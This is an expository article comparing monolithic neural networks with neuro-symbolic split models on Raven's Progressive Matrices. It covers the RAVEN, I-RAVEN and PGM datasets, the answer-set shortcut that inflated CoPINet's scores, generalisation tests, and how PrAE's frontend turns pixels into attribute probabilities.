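# Separating perception from symbolic reasoning in neuro-symbolic models: interpretability and systematic generalisation on Raven-style tasks

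## Raven's matrices, the two designs and the two claims

Neuro-symbolic models combine a neural network, which learns from examples, with a symbolic program, which applies explicit operations to named quantities. Researchers have tried them on many problems that require both perception and reasoning, such as answering questions about a picture. One common choice is Raven's Progressive Matrices, an old intelligence test, because its drawings are simple but its reasoning can be hard. To solve a puzzle, one has to identify what a few small drawings contain, find the pattern they follow and pick the drawing that continues it. A single neural network can learn the whole task, from pixels to answer. Alternatively, a designer can split the task, using a neural network to read the drawings and a symbolic program to do the reasoning. Those who favour the split expect to be able to follow how the model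 reaches its answers, and expect it to cope better with puzzles unlike those in its training.

### The puzzle

John Raven developed the first version of the test in the 1930s for a study of the genetic and environmental causes of intellectual disability. Yang and Kunda (2023), in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, recount that Raven carried out the study in homes, schools and noisy workplaces and that some participants could not read, so the test had to be short and free of words. It was based on Charles Spearman's theory that one general ability underlies performance on all mental tests. AI researchers became interested in the matrices because scores on them correlate strongly with scores on other intelligence tests.

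A typical puzzle is a 3×3 grid of panels with the bottom-right panel missing. The solver sees the other eight, called the context panels, and must choose the panel that completes the grid from eight candidates, so random guessing succeeds 12.5% of the time. Each panel contains a few geometric figures, and a rule can govern any of five attributes: position, number, type (such as triangle or square), size and colour (a shade of grey).

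The standard catalogue of rules comes from *What One Intelligence Test Measures* (Carpenter, Just and Shell, 1990), which found that five types of rule cover almost all the problems in the advanced version of Raven's test. The datasets now most common in AI research reduce these to four families, which apply along rows. The examples below show each family applied to the number of figures.

| Rule family | What holds in each row | Example rows | Missing value |
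|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | the value stays the same | (2,2,2), (4,4,4), (1,1,?) | 1 |
| Progression | the value rises or falls by a fixed step | (1,2,3), (2,3,4), (1,2,?) | 3 |
| Arithmetic | the third value is the sum or difference of the first two | (1,2,3), (1,3,4), (1,2,?) | 3 |
| Distribute three | the same three values appear in some order | (1,2,4), (4,1,2), (2,4,?) | 1 |

The running example uses the arithmetic rows in the table, which come from *Abstract Spatial-Temporal Reasoning via Probabilistic Abduction and Execution* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021). Suppose that every panel has room for up to four figures and that only their number matters. The top row, (1,2,3), fits three of the families. It fits progression because the count rises by one each time, arithmetic because the first two counts add up to the third, and distribute three because the row contains one each of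 1, 2 and 3. The middle row, (1,3,4), rules out progression because the count rises by two and then by one, and it rules out distribute three because it contains a 4 and no 2. Addition still works, since 1 + 3 = 4. In the bottom row, addition gives 1 + 2 = 3, so the missing panel must have three figures. A full solution repeats this for type, size and colour and then looks for the candidate with all the required values.

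In this example, someone who ignored the middle row and settled on progression would also answer 3, as would someone who settled on distribute three. A correct answer is therefore rather weak evidence that the solver found the correct rule, which matters when people cite a model's answers as proof of its reasoning.

### Three datasets

Raven drew the original problems by hand, and there are far too few of them to train a neural network, so researchers write programs that generate puzzles in the same style. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *RAVEN*, generated 70,000 puzzles, 10,000 for each of seven configurations. In Center, a panel has one object in the middle. In 2x2Grid and 3x3Grid, objects occupy some of the cells of a grid. The other four configurations combine two components, each with its own rules. Left-Right and Up-Down put one object on each side, Out-InCenter puts an object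 inside a larger one, and Out-InGrid puts a 2×2 grid of objects inside a larger object.

The RAVEN generator chooses one rule for each attribute, picks values that obey it and then draws the picture. The four rule families come in eight variants, because progression can go up or down by one or two and arithmetic can add or subtract. Two other properties, the rotation of objects and whether the objects in a panel look alike, vary as noise and never follow a rule. Since every picture starts as a symbolic description, the dataset records the contents of each of its 1.12 million panels. Later researchers could use such records to check what a model had extracted from an image. The generator makes the seven wrong candidates by altering one attribute of the right answer at a time. This left statistical clues in the answer sets, so Hu and colleagues later released I-RAVEN, which has the same seven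 configurations but builds its candidates in a way that removes the clues.

The older large dataset is PGM, short for Procedurally Generated Matrices, which Barrett, Hill and colleagues introduced in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (2018). A PGM puzzle has between one and four rules, and each rule is a triple of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute, such as a progression in the colour of shapes. The relations, which differ somewhat from RAVEN's, are progression, a close relative of distribute three, and the logical operations AND, OR and XOR. Under XOR, the third panel contains whatever appears in exactly one of the first two. PGM puzzles are simpler in one respect, because they average 1.37 rules against 6.29 in RAVEN, according to Zhang, Gao and colleagues. PGM has eight regimes, each of which makes the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles in one known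 respect. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) reports 1.2 million training problems and 200,000 test problems for each regime.

### One network or two parts

A monolithic network takes in the pixels of all the panels and outputs a choice, with no separately defined stage for perception or reasoning. Barrett and colleagues' network, for example, turns each panel into a vector (a list of numbers), compares the vectors in pairs and adds up the results to score a candidate. It scores all eight candidates this way and chooses the one with the highest score. The vectors may well contain information about how many figures are in a panel, but the designers didn't specify where, and the training rewards only the final choice.

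A split model has a designated place for that information. Its frontend, a neural network, processes one panel at a time and outputs probabilities over attribute values. For the first panel of the running example, it might give perhaps 95% that there is one figure and 5% that there are two. The backend receives only these probabilities. It infers which rule best explains the context panels (abduction), applies that rule to the last row to predict the missing panel (execution) and selects the candidate whose attribute probabilities are closest to the prediction. Zhang, Jia and colleagues, who introduced this design for matrices, contrast it with "one monolithic neural model" and point out that a designer could replace either part and keep the other.

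The symbolic backend is much older than the perceptual frontend. Carpenter, Just and Shell recorded the eye movements of twelve students who talked aloud as they worked through Raven's problems. The students broke each problem into pieces and stated the rules one by one, often several seconds apart. The number of rules in a problem, excluding constant ones, accounted for 57% of the variation in error rates between problems. Carpenter and colleagues used these observations to build two computer simulations, FAIRAVEN, which performed like the median student, and BETTERAVEN, which performed like one of the best. BETTERAVEN could induce more abstract relations and keep track of more goals at once.

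Programs of this kind had a large advantage, however. Zhang, Gao and colleagues note that the programs usually started from a symbolic description of the picture and had the rule operations built in. To show how much this helps, the same researchers wrote a simple solver that has both and picks the candidate that satisfies the most constraints. It scored 100% on RAVEN, where college students averaged 84%. Once someone has supplied the symbols and the rules, solving the puzzle is a matter of search. The hard part is extracting the symbols from pixels, which introduces errors, and getting the rules without relying on the designer to supply them.

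Human solvers must also work out which features of the figures to compare, a difficulty that the datasets mostly remove. Carpenter and colleagues describe a problem in which rectangles, curves and straight lines appear in every row. Solvers find the regularity only when they group the figures by whether they lie horizontally or vertically, though the natural guess is to group them by shape. In a split model for RAVEN, the designer has already chosen number, type, size and colour as the features to compare.

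### The argument from systematicity

People who expect symbols to help a neural network generalise usually cite a paper about the human mind, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988). Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that networks of simple interconnected units are the right model of thought. They defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking consists of operations on structured symbolic expressions, roughly as in a conventional computer.

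Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from the observation that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity. If people learned a language by memorising a phrase book, they would often understand one such sentence but not the other, since one can learn any entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by saying that the two sentences have the same parts in different arrangements, and that the thoughts behind them do too. In a connectionist network, the fact that some unit stands for one thought implies nothing about which other thoughts the network can represent. One can build a network that represents only one of the two thoughts as easily as one that represents both, so connectionism does not explain why minds are never limited to one.

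Fodor and Pylyshyn also present an older argument, from productivity. People can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences, and a finite mind can do this only if it builds complex representations out of simpler ones by applying rules repeatedly. Connectionists replied that human abilities are not really unlimited. The systematicity argument does not assume that they are, so Fodor and Pylyshyn rely mainly on that argument.

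The dispute continued for decades. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had often tried to represent structure in networks, so structure could not be what divided the two sides. Several such models followed, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they met the challenge. Part of the difficulty is that the challenge is a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* sets out. If a network cannot explain systematicity, it is an inadequate theory of the mind, but if it does so by implementing a symbol system, it is no alternative to the symbolic theory.

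The designer of a split model can accept the dilemma, because the model was never meant as an alternative to symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn leave room for such a hybrid. They don't object to networks carrying out symbolic operations, and they suggest that networks might be good models of mental processes that amount to statistical inference. Recognising a grey triangle in a drawing seems to be a plausible example of such a process.

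Still, the argument supports hybrids less than their designers' frequent appeals to it suggest. It concerns a regularity in human minds and how to explain it, so how well a particular network, trained in a particular way, will do on matrix puzzles has to be tested. The argument also does not require the backend to contain a list of explicit rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn insist that a Classical machine can have its rules wired in, and that only the data it operates on need explicit structure. Even a perfectly systematic backend will make consistent errors if the frontend gives it the wrong values.

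Whether a split model has the right sort of structure depends on how its rules use the panel descriptions. A description such as "number 3, size 2, colour 5" looks a lot like a bundle of features. Fodor and Pylyshyn reject the idea of representing "John loves the girl" as a bundle such as "John-as-agent" and "girl-as-patient", because "girl-as-agent" would then be an unrelated feature. The rules avoid this problem by using variables. Under the addition rule, if the first panel of a row has m figures and the second has l, the third has m + l, for any m and l. The same value can occur anywhere in the grid, and the rule can use it there. A rule found in (1,3,4) therefore also applies to (1,2,?).

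### What "interpretable" can mean

Zhang, Jia and colleagues say that earlier models gave up transparency and interpretability for accuracy, and that their design offers a more interpretable account of the reasoning. "Interpretable" covers at least three properties here, and a model can have one without the others.

The weakest is readability, which means that a person can read the intermediate state. In a split model, the frontend's output for the fifth panel can include "number: 3", whereas the intermediate state of a monolithic network is a few hundred unlabelled numbers.

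A stronger property is faithfulness, which means that what one reads actually explains the answer. Suppose the display shows "addition" and the model picks the panel with three figures. The explanation is faithful if the model chose that panel because it inferred addition and computed 1 + 2. It is unfaithful if the model reached the answer another way, or if the value labelled "number" also carries information about something else, such as size.

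Barrett and colleagues provide a case where one claim holds without the other. They trained their monolithic network to output, next to its answer, a string of twelve binary digits that says which relations, objects and attributes play a part in the puzzle. They call these outputs "symbolic explanations", and learning to produce them improved the network's generalisation. The string is readable, but the network does not compute its answer from it. It is a second output with its own term in the training objective, so it can describe the puzzle, perhaps quite accurately, without describing how the network solved it. The string also doesn't record which relation goes with which attribute. If a puzzle has a progression in the colour of shapes and an XOR on the position of lines, the string just marks progression, XOR, colour, position, shape and line as present.

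The third property is correctability, which means that a person can change the intermediate state and predict what will happen. Suppose the frontend finds three figures in the eighth panel of the running example, when there are only two. The backend then adds 1 and 3 and looks for a candidate with four figures. A person who spots the error can change the 3 to a 2, and the predicted number of figures should change to three. The twelve-digit string can't be used to correct the answer in this way, because changing the string leaves the answer the same.

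A split model is partly interpretable by design, because the backend has no access to the pixels and anything that influences the choice must go through the attribute probabilities. But those probabilities may not match their labels, since training can make the output under "size" useful for getting answers right without making it a measure of size. Zhang, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the final choice may be wrong even when the rule is right, because the rule operates on whatever values the frontend supplied.

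### What "generalisation" can mean

Machine-learning tests use puzzles that were not in the model's training data. These puzzles usually come from the same generator as the training puzzles, with the same settings, so success shows only that the model has not memorised individual puzzles. To show systematic generalisation, a model must also solve puzzles that combine familiar parts in ways left out of its training.

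*Learning Algebraic Representation for Systematic Generalization in Abstract Reasoning* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) turns the philosophical terms into three tests. It classifies the rules by how many values they take as input. Constant and progression are unary, because each panel follows from the one before. Arithmetic is binary, because two panels determine the third. Distribute three is ternary and concerns the whole row. Each test has 10,000 puzzles in the 3x3Grid configuration.

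Systematicity here means that a model which has learned some variants of a rule type can handle the others. For example, it might train on progressions that go up by one and be tested on progressions that go up by two. Productivity means that a model which has learned a simple operation can handle repeated applications of it. In this case the training puzzles have only unary rules and the test puzzles only binary ones. Adding three to a number is the same as taking the next number three times, so a model that has learned the step from 1 to 2 to 3 should, on this view, also handle arithmetic such as (1,3,4). Localism is the reverse, in that the model trains on arithmetic and must then solve progressions, whose single steps are the components of addition.

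These notions are narrower than those in the philosophical debate. For Fodor and Pylyshyn, productivity was the capacity for an unlimited number of thoughts, whereas the matrix version tests one extension, from progression to addition. Whether addition is "contained" in progression also depends on how the model represents numbers. If it has learned the values as unrelated categories, they have no order, so it cannot add by repeatedly moving to the next number.

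PGM's regimes put more emphasis on recombination. In one, Barrett and colleagues kept 40 of the 400 possible pairs of rules out of training, so both rules of such a pair appear in training but never together. In another, they held out seven of the 29 possible triples. A model might then be trained on progressions in shape size, and on colour under other rules, but have to apply progression to colour for the first time in the test. A third regime trains on the lower half of the range of colours or sizes and tests on the upper half, which requires extrapolation to new values more than recombination of old ones. With RAVEN, a model can also be trained on one configuration, such as 2x2Grid, and tested on the other six.

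### The two claims

The case for splitting perception from reasoning thus consists of two claims. They need different evidence because a model could be easy to interpret but useless on unfamiliar puzzles, or could generalise very well without anyone understanding how.

The transparency claim is that a person can read, trust and correct what happens inside a split model in a way that is impossible with a monolithic network. It gains support if the frontend's values match the records of what the panels contain, if the inferred rule is the true one when the answer is right, and if correcting a single value changes the answer as it should under that rule. High accuracy on the puzzles does not establish any of these, as the trap in the running example shows. A model that answers correctly while inferring the wrong rules or misreading the attributes would be evidence against the claim. The claim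 would also be much less interesting if a simple classifier could extract the same attributes from a monolithic network and editing them there had the same effect.

The generalisation claim is that a split model does better than a monolithic network on combinations that were absent from training. A higher score on the tests just described, after training on the same puzzles, would support the claim, but the comparison is seldom even because the designer of a split model usually supplies the list of attributes and their possible values, and often the rules too. Zhang, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs strong prior knowledge of this sort. If a backend already contains addition, a test involving addition is new only for the frontend, and a good score reflects the rule the designer supplied. Success with rules that nobody wrote down in advance would be stronger evidence, as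 would an advantage that persists when the monolithic network gets equivalent information in another form. The claim would be weaker if the advantage vanished once the test went beyond the designer's lists, or if monolithic networks closed the gap through better training alone. When a split model fails, one can replace the frontend's output with the true attribute values, a procedure known as oracle perception. Errors that disappear came from misreading the pictures, and any that remain come from the reasoning.

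## Monolithic networks: what they score and what they exploit

The simplest monolithic network treats a matrix puzzle as a single picture. It stacks the eight context panels and the eight candidates like the colour layers of a photograph, then uses an ordinary image-recognition network to pick one of the candidates. Barrett and colleagues tested this approach on the neutral regime of PGM, in which the test puzzles are generated in the same way as the training puzzles. A small convolutional network answered 33.0% correctly, and ResNet-50, a much deeper one, answered 42.0%. The networks that do much better have more built-in structure, some of which resembles what a designer would put in a split model.

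### Three designs

The network that compares panels in pairs is Barrett and colleagues' Wild Relation Network, or WReN. They named it after Mary Wild, who helped her husband John Raven develop the matrices. A tag on each panel's vector records the panel's place in the grid. To score candidate k, WReN puts it in the empty cell, which gives a set of nine vectors, and computes

score(k) = f( Σ g(y, z) ),

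where the sum runs over all pairs of vectors y and z in the set. The network g takes two panels and outputs a vector that describes how they relate, and the network f turns the total into a score. WReN uses the same g for every pair and the same f and g for every candidate. It answered 62.6% of the neutral puzzles correctly. A version of ResNet that also scored the candidates one at a time reached only 48.0%, so the comparison of pairs seems to be worth something in itself.

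*Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) describes this design as reasoning in two stages, first relating panels to each other and then judging the relations as a whole. Sharing g across all pairs also makes it harder for the network to memorise quirks of individual panels. But comparing pairs is awkward for rules that involve three panels. In the row (1,3,4), no two panels show that the third number is the sum of the first two, so f has to reconstruct that relation from a sum over pairs. *Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices with Multi-Layer Relation Networks* (2020) attributes WReN's modest results partly to its single round of pairwise comparison.

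Poor perception may be another reason. On single-rule puzzles, WReN scored 80.1% when the rule governed the number of shapes and 26.4% when it governed their size. Barrett and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble telling similar sizes apart. Supplying the true sizes (oracle perception) would settle the question, but WReN has no place to insert them.

CoPINet, short for Contrastive Perceptual Inference network, comes from the group that later introduced the split design for matrices. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting*, started from the observation that people learn a concept more easily when they can compare cases. For each candidate a, CoPINet computes features F(a) of the matrix that the candidate would complete, and then applies a contrast module:

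contrast(a) = F(a) − h( Σ F(a′) ),

where the sum runs over all eight candidates and h is a small learned layer that extracts what they have in common. What remains is whatever sets one candidate apart from the rest. CoPINet repeats this step several times before it outputs a score.

CoPINet also has a separate inference branch, which receives only the context panels and picks one rule for each attribute. Its layout resembles the backend of a split model, but the attributes and rules are only numbered slots, and each "rule" is a vector that the network learns. Nothing in the training makes slot two stand for size or vector five stand for addition.

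CoPINet's designers wanted its answer to stay the same if someone swapped two rows or shuffled the candidates, and they criticised WReN for its position tags. Removing the tags cut WReN's score on PGM from 77.9% to 49.1% (both with extra training on the rule labels), which they took as a sign that WReN had been memorising positions instead of reasoning. A more innocent explanation is that, without tags, WReN adds up an unordered collection of pairs and cannot tell which panels share a row, which any solver would need to know to find a row-wise rule.

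The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2020, comes closest to the structure of a symbolic rule. It cuts a panel's features into slices and applies the same small network to every slice, and it reuses modules in the same way to compare slices across panels. *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022), a survey, describes SCL as reasoning about relations both within and between panels. If one slice came to encode size and another colour, a shared module could learn progression once and apply it to both, much as a symbolic rule applies to any value of a variable. However, the slices are not labelled, and training does not force each one to encode exactly one attribute.

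"Monolithic" is therefore a matter of degree. All three networks process panels separately before relating them, CoPINet has something like a rule-inference stage, and SCL has something like attributes. But none of them has a stage where the designer has fixed what each number means.

### How the candidates gave away the answer

CoPINet answered 91.4% of RAVEN's test puzzles correctly, against 84.4% for college students. Its only training labels were the correct answers, and it still beat the students when trained on half as many puzzles. Removing the inference branch lowered its score to 90.0%. Also replacing the contrastive training objective with a standard one lowered it to 86.2%, and then removing the contrast module lowered it to 20.8%. Zhang, Jia and colleagues concluded that contrast is arguably crucial to reasoning in both machines and people.

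The true explanation is probably less flattering, and it lies in RAVEN's wrong candidates, each of which differs from the right answer in a single attribute. Zhang, Gao and colleagues expected this to make the puzzles harder, since a solver would have to notice small differences. Suppose that the right answer to the running example has three triangles of size 2 and colour 5. The eight candidates might then be these:

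| Candidate | Number | Type | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | square | 2 | 5 |
| B | 4 | triangle | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | triangle | 2 | 8 |
| D | 3 | triangle | 4 | 5 |
| E | 3 | triangle | 2 | 5 |
| F | 1 | triangle | 2 | 5 |
| G | 3 | circle | 2 | 5 |
| H | 3 | triangle | 2 | 1 |

Six of the candidates have three figures, six have triangles, seven have size 2 and six have colour 5. E, the right answer, is the only candidate with the most common value in every column. Someone could therefore solve the puzzle by counting these values, without seeing the context panels or knowing that the puzzle involves addition.

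CoPINet's contrast module is well suited to this kind of counting. If the features simply listed the attribute values, the sum over the eight candidates would consist mostly of threes, triangles, twos and fives. Subtracting that common part would leave almost nothing of E and an obvious remainder for each of the others, so the module could find the answer without using any rule.

Training a network on the candidates alone directly tests for such clues, because without the context it should do no better than chance. Barrett and colleagues ran this test on PGM, where ResNet-50 scored 22.4% against a chance level of 12.5%, so PGM's candidates also contain clues, though weak ones. The problem was far worse on RAVEN. *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues, 2022) reports that CoPINet scored even higher with the candidates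 alone than with the whole puzzle, citing the I-RAVEN researchers for the finding.

In hindsight, some of CoPINet's results suggested the same thing. Adding the contrast module raised its score by 65 points on RAVEN but only by 9 on PGM, where the clue is weaker. CoPINet also learned suspiciously fast on RAVEN, reaching 44.5% after 658 training puzzles, but only 32.4% on PGM after 75,000. The datasets differ in other ways, so neither comparison is conclusive by itself.

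I-RAVEN keeps RAVEN's context panels but builds the candidates with Hu and colleagues' attribute bisection tree. At each step, the tree keeps an attribute's value in half the candidates and changes it in the other half. In the running example, the number might be 3 or 4, the type triangle or square, and the colour 5 or 8, with size fixed at 2, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 candidates. Each of the varying values appears four times, so counting values no longer singles out any candidate.

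On these puzzles, CoPINet's score fell to 46.1%. The table gives the averages Hersche and colleagues report, with two split models for comparison. PrAE introduced the split design for matrices, and NVSA is Hersche and colleagues' own model, whose backend reasons with long vectors. DCNet, the Dual-Contrast Network, is a later monolithic network that also relies on contrast. Hersche and colleagues reran SCL and PrAE themselves and took the other four rivals' scores from earlier papers.

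| Model | Kind | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| WReN | monolithic | 14.7% | 23.8% |
| ResNet | monolithic | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| CoPINet | monolithic | 91.4% | 46.1% |
| DCNet | monolithic | 93.6% | 49.4% |
| SCL | monolithic | 87.2% | 84.3% |
| PrAE | split | 60.3% | 71.1% |
| NVSA | split | 87.7% | 88.1% |

CoPINet still did much better than chance, so it must have learned something about the rules. But the two networks that led on RAVEN each lost more than 40 points without the clue, and nothing in their internal states had indicated that they would. CoPINet's inference branch still chose a "rule" for every attribute, but those rules were uninterpretable, so nobody could notice that they hardly mattered.

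A split model of this kind cannot use the clue, because it predicts the missing panel before it processes any candidate and then compares the prediction with each one separately. This advantage comes from the order of the steps, not from the symbols. WReN could not count values across the candidates either, because it scores each one without access to the other seven. Its score rose on I-RAVEN, as did PrAE's, probably because most of I-RAVEN's wrong candidates differ from the right answer in two or three attributes instead of one. A solver that gets only some attributes right can therefore reject them more often.

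### Scores on the corrected puzzles

Once the clue is gone, monolithic and split models score fairly close to each other. NVSA's average on RAVEN is 0.5 points above SCL's, less than SCL varies between runs. On I-RAVEN, Hersche and colleagues report a lead of 4.2 points for NVSA, though the averages in their table differ by 3.8. NVSA also had more help, because its designers wrote the rules into the backend and trained it with the true rule for every attribute as well as the right answer.

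The averages hide large differences between configurations. With a single object in the centre, SCL scored 99.9%, NVSA 99.8% and PrAE 83.8% on I-RAVEN. *Towards Learning to Reason* (Hersche, Camposampiero and colleagues) lists the same three numbers, but they are copied from the NVSA paper and so are not independent confirmation. SCL also scored above 97% on Left-Right, Up-Down and Out-InCenter, and it beat NVSA on Out-InGrid, 82.6% to 67.1%. NVSA's overall lead must therefore come almost entirely from the two plain grids, where SCL scored 68.9% with four cells and 43.0% with nine.

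Other researchers disagree on these scores. Song and Yuan (2025), in *Johnny*, list SCL at 91.6% on RAVEN and 95.0% on I-RAVEN, with 96.2% on the 2x2Grid configuration and 89.5% on 3x3Grid. Those figures put SCL ahead of NVSA by almost 4 points on RAVEN and 7 on I-RAVEN. The amount of training data might explain part of the disagreement. Hersche and colleagues trained a separate SCL for each configuration, on 6,000 puzzles each, while a network trained on all seven configurations together would have 42,000. Because SCL scores higher than NVSA in one rerun and lower in another, a difference of a few points between them is no evidence for or against splitting perception from reasoning.

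The results for another monolithic network, MRNet, vary in the same way. Hersche and colleagues obtained 74.7% on RAVEN when they reran it, whereas Song and Yuan list 96.6%. On PGM, Hersche and colleagues describe NVSA's 68.3% as competitive with their rerun of MRNet, whereas Song and Yuan list MRNet at 94.5% and SCL at 88.9%. Researchers who rerun a competitor's network may not find its best settings, and they have less reason to keep looking than its designers had.

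The results so far date from 2018 to 2023, apart from the later listings. By 2025, neural networks were scoring close to 100% on the ordinary tests. Song and Yuan's network, Johnny, scored 99.4% on RAVEN, 99.6% on I-RAVEN and 99.0% on PGM, and two older networks in their comparison had already scored 98.7% and 99.1% on I-RAVEN. NVSA scored 99.0% on I-RAVEN when its frontend was trained on the true attributes of every object, but only 88.1% without those labels. So on familiar kinds of puzzles, a neural network can now match the best split model in these comparisons without symbols or attribute labels.

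Johnny is hard to classify because it has the two stages of a split model but passes unnamed learned vectors between them. The first module cuts each panel into patches and turns every patch into a vector. The second takes the vectors for one patch position from all nine panels and scores them, then repeats this for every position and averages the scores. Song and Yuan explicitly separate representation from reasoning, so Johnny shows that a model can have this separation without using symbols. The result is about as hard to interpret as WReN.

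Song and Yuan also attribute networks' heavy dependence on the candidates to how they are trained. A network that learns only from right and wrong answers uses the wrong answers it receives to find the boundary between the two, so gaps in those answers leave the boundary imprecise. Their remedy is to supply more wrong answers. Johnny learns a dictionary of 256 vectors that can stand in for pieces of any training image, and during training the reasoning module must rank the entry that best matches the right answer above the other 255. This helped only a little, since the two modules already scored 99.0% on I-RAVEN without the dictionary. Johnny also generalised poorly to some unfamiliar puzzles, scoring just 18.8% in PGM's extrapolation regime.

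### Training with a rule left out

*A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (Li, 2025) tested how networks handle rules missing from their training. Li made two reduced versions of I-RAVEN's training set. One omits every puzzle in which any attribute follows a progression, and the other also omits puzzles with arithmetic rules. Li then tested each trained network on puzzles that use only rules from its training and on puzzles that use only omitted rules.

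Li trained three networks in this way. CoPINet and DCNet received images. The third was a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and Li trained it from scratch on text. The text listed each object's position, then numbers for its type, size, colour and angle, and the transformer had to write the description of the missing panel.

| Network | Input | Progression omitted: familiar rules | Progression omitted: omitted rule | Both omitted: familiar rules | Both omitted: omitted rules |
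|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | text | 92.6% | 47.0% | 93.4% | 31.5% |
| CoPINet | images | 58.5% | 30.3% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| DCNet | images | 56.9% | 36.4% | 77.4% | 23.9% |

All three did far worse on rules omitted from training, and CoPINet fell close to chance. Yet CoPINet's accuracy on familiar rules rose from 58.5% to 72.8%, even though it had been trained on fewer rules. Li attributes this to the remaining puzzles being simpler and less varied, which left less to learn.

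The transformer received the true attributes, while the other two models had to extract them from pixels, so its lead does not show that it reasons better. Its failure on rules omitted from training is more informative, because misread pictures cannot explain it. Even with perfect symbols as input, it answered fewer than half of the progression puzzles correctly. Supplying symbols is evidently not enough if the part that reasons over them has learned only the rules in its training set.

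Li also found that the transformer could write mostly correct symbols and still choose the wrong candidate. In the Center configuration, with progression omitted, 96.9% of the symbols it wrote were correct, but it chose the right candidate only 45.3% of the time. Much of a panel's description is easy to get right, and the candidates may differ in only one or two symbols, so one error in the wrong place is enough to select another candidate.

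The second test was probably especially hard because of the rules it omitted. Without progression and arithmetic, only constant and distribute three remain, and a network can solve both by checking which values are the same, without learning that 3 comes between 2 and 4. Training on arithmetic can teach a network the order of the values, which may be why the transformer did better on progressions when the training set still contained arithmetic. People already know this order, and it is built into a split model whose designer has written the numbers and their addition into the backend. Li did not include a split model, so the study shows how poorly these networks handle a missing rule but not whether a split model would do better if its designer had left out the same rule.

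## The frontend: from pixels to probabilities over attributes

Li's transformer received its symbols as text, but a model that separates perception from reasoning has to extract them from an image. PrAE's frontend cuts a panel into regions and examines each separately, whereas NVSA's turns the whole panel into one long vector. Both frontends produce the same kind of description, but they make different mistakes.

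### One panel through PrAE

The frontend of PrAE (Probabilistic Abduction and Execution) processes all sixteen panels, context and candidates, independently and in the same way. A window slides across each panel and passes one region at a time to a small neural network with four branches. One branch outputs the probability that the region contains an object. The other three output probabilities for the object's type, size and colour, assuming there is one. Zhang and colleagues, who designed PrAE, train this network through the backend, using the correct answers and the true rules but no attribute labels.

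Rules govern panels, not regions, so PrAE must next combine the regions into a summary of the panel. This step is pure arithmetic, with nothing to learn. Take the second panel of the bottom row in the running example, (1,2,?), which has two figures. Suppose they occupy the upper cells of a 2×2 grid, and the network gives presence probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 for those cells and 0.1 and 0.05 for the empty cells below. With N regions, the probability that the panel contains k objects is

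P(Number = k) = Σ Π P(b_j = B_j),

where b_j is 1 if region j contains an object and 0 if it is empty. B is one possible arrangement of objects, written as a string of N zeros and ones. The product runs over the regions, and the sum runs over all arrangements with exactly k ones.

Six arrangements have two objects. The true one, 1100, has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.6156, where the last two factors are the probabilities that the lower cells are empty. The other five total 0.0365, so P(Number = 2) is 0.652. Panels in these puzzles always contain at least one object, so PrAE discards the empty arrangement and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, which raises P(Number = 2) to 0.663.

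| Objects | Arrangements | Probability | After excluding the empty panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.017 | – |
| 1 | 4 | 0.225 | 0.229 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.652 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.102 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The position attribute uses the same arrangements without grouping them by number, so it has 15 possible values in a 2×2 grid. Type, size and colour need one more step, which Hersche and colleagues write out for NVSA. To get the probability that a panel's type is "triangle", they multiply the probability of each arrangement by the probability that every object in it is a triangle, then add the results. The probability left after doing this for all five types goes to an extra value, meaning that the panel's objects differ in type.

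### Why the frontend outputs probabilities

A simpler frontend would pass on only the most probable value, here "number: 2". Older symbolic solvers worked with such definite values, and Zhang and colleagues object that these solvers cannot handle the uncertainty from imperfect perception.

The top row of the puzzle is (1,2,3). Suppose the frontend gives its middle panel a 55% chance of having one figure and a 45% chance of having two. Taking the more probable value turns the row into (1,1,3), which fits none of the four rule families, so the backend can't find a rule. If the backend receives both probabilities, it can also test (1,2,3). That row and the middle row of the puzzle both fit addition, so addition scores highest, and the information from the other panels corrects the mistake in this one.

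Probabilities also make it possible to train the frontend through the backend. A neural network learns through small adjustments that each reduce the error slightly. If the frontend passed on only definite values, most small adjustments would leave its output unchanged and a few would make it jump, for example from 1 to 2, so the error could not be used to determine which way to adjust. With probabilities, a change from 0.45 to 0.46 slightly changes the score of each candidate. PrAE is trained this way because it has no attribute labels, so the backend is the only source of information about whether the frontend was right.

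The drawback is that uncertainty compounds with the number of objects. If a panel certainly contains one object and the frontend assigns a probability of 0.9 to its being a triangle, the panel's type is "triangle" with probability 0.9. For four such triangles this falls to 0.9⁴ = 0.66, and for nine to 0.9⁹ = 0.39. In NVSA's version of the calculation, nearly all of the other 0.61 goes to the value for panels with mixed shapes, so that value becomes the most probable even though the most probable shape was correct for every object.

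Zhang and colleagues blame this accumulation for PrAE's poor results on 3x3Grid. Its network identified the sizes of single objects there about as well as on 2x2Grid, but the backend inferred the wrong size rule much more often. NVSA has the same weakness. On I-RAVEN's 3x3Grid puzzles, it scored 54.3% when Hersche and colleagues trained its frontend through the backend and 97.1% when they trained the frontend on the true attributes. The backend involves no learning and was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from perception.

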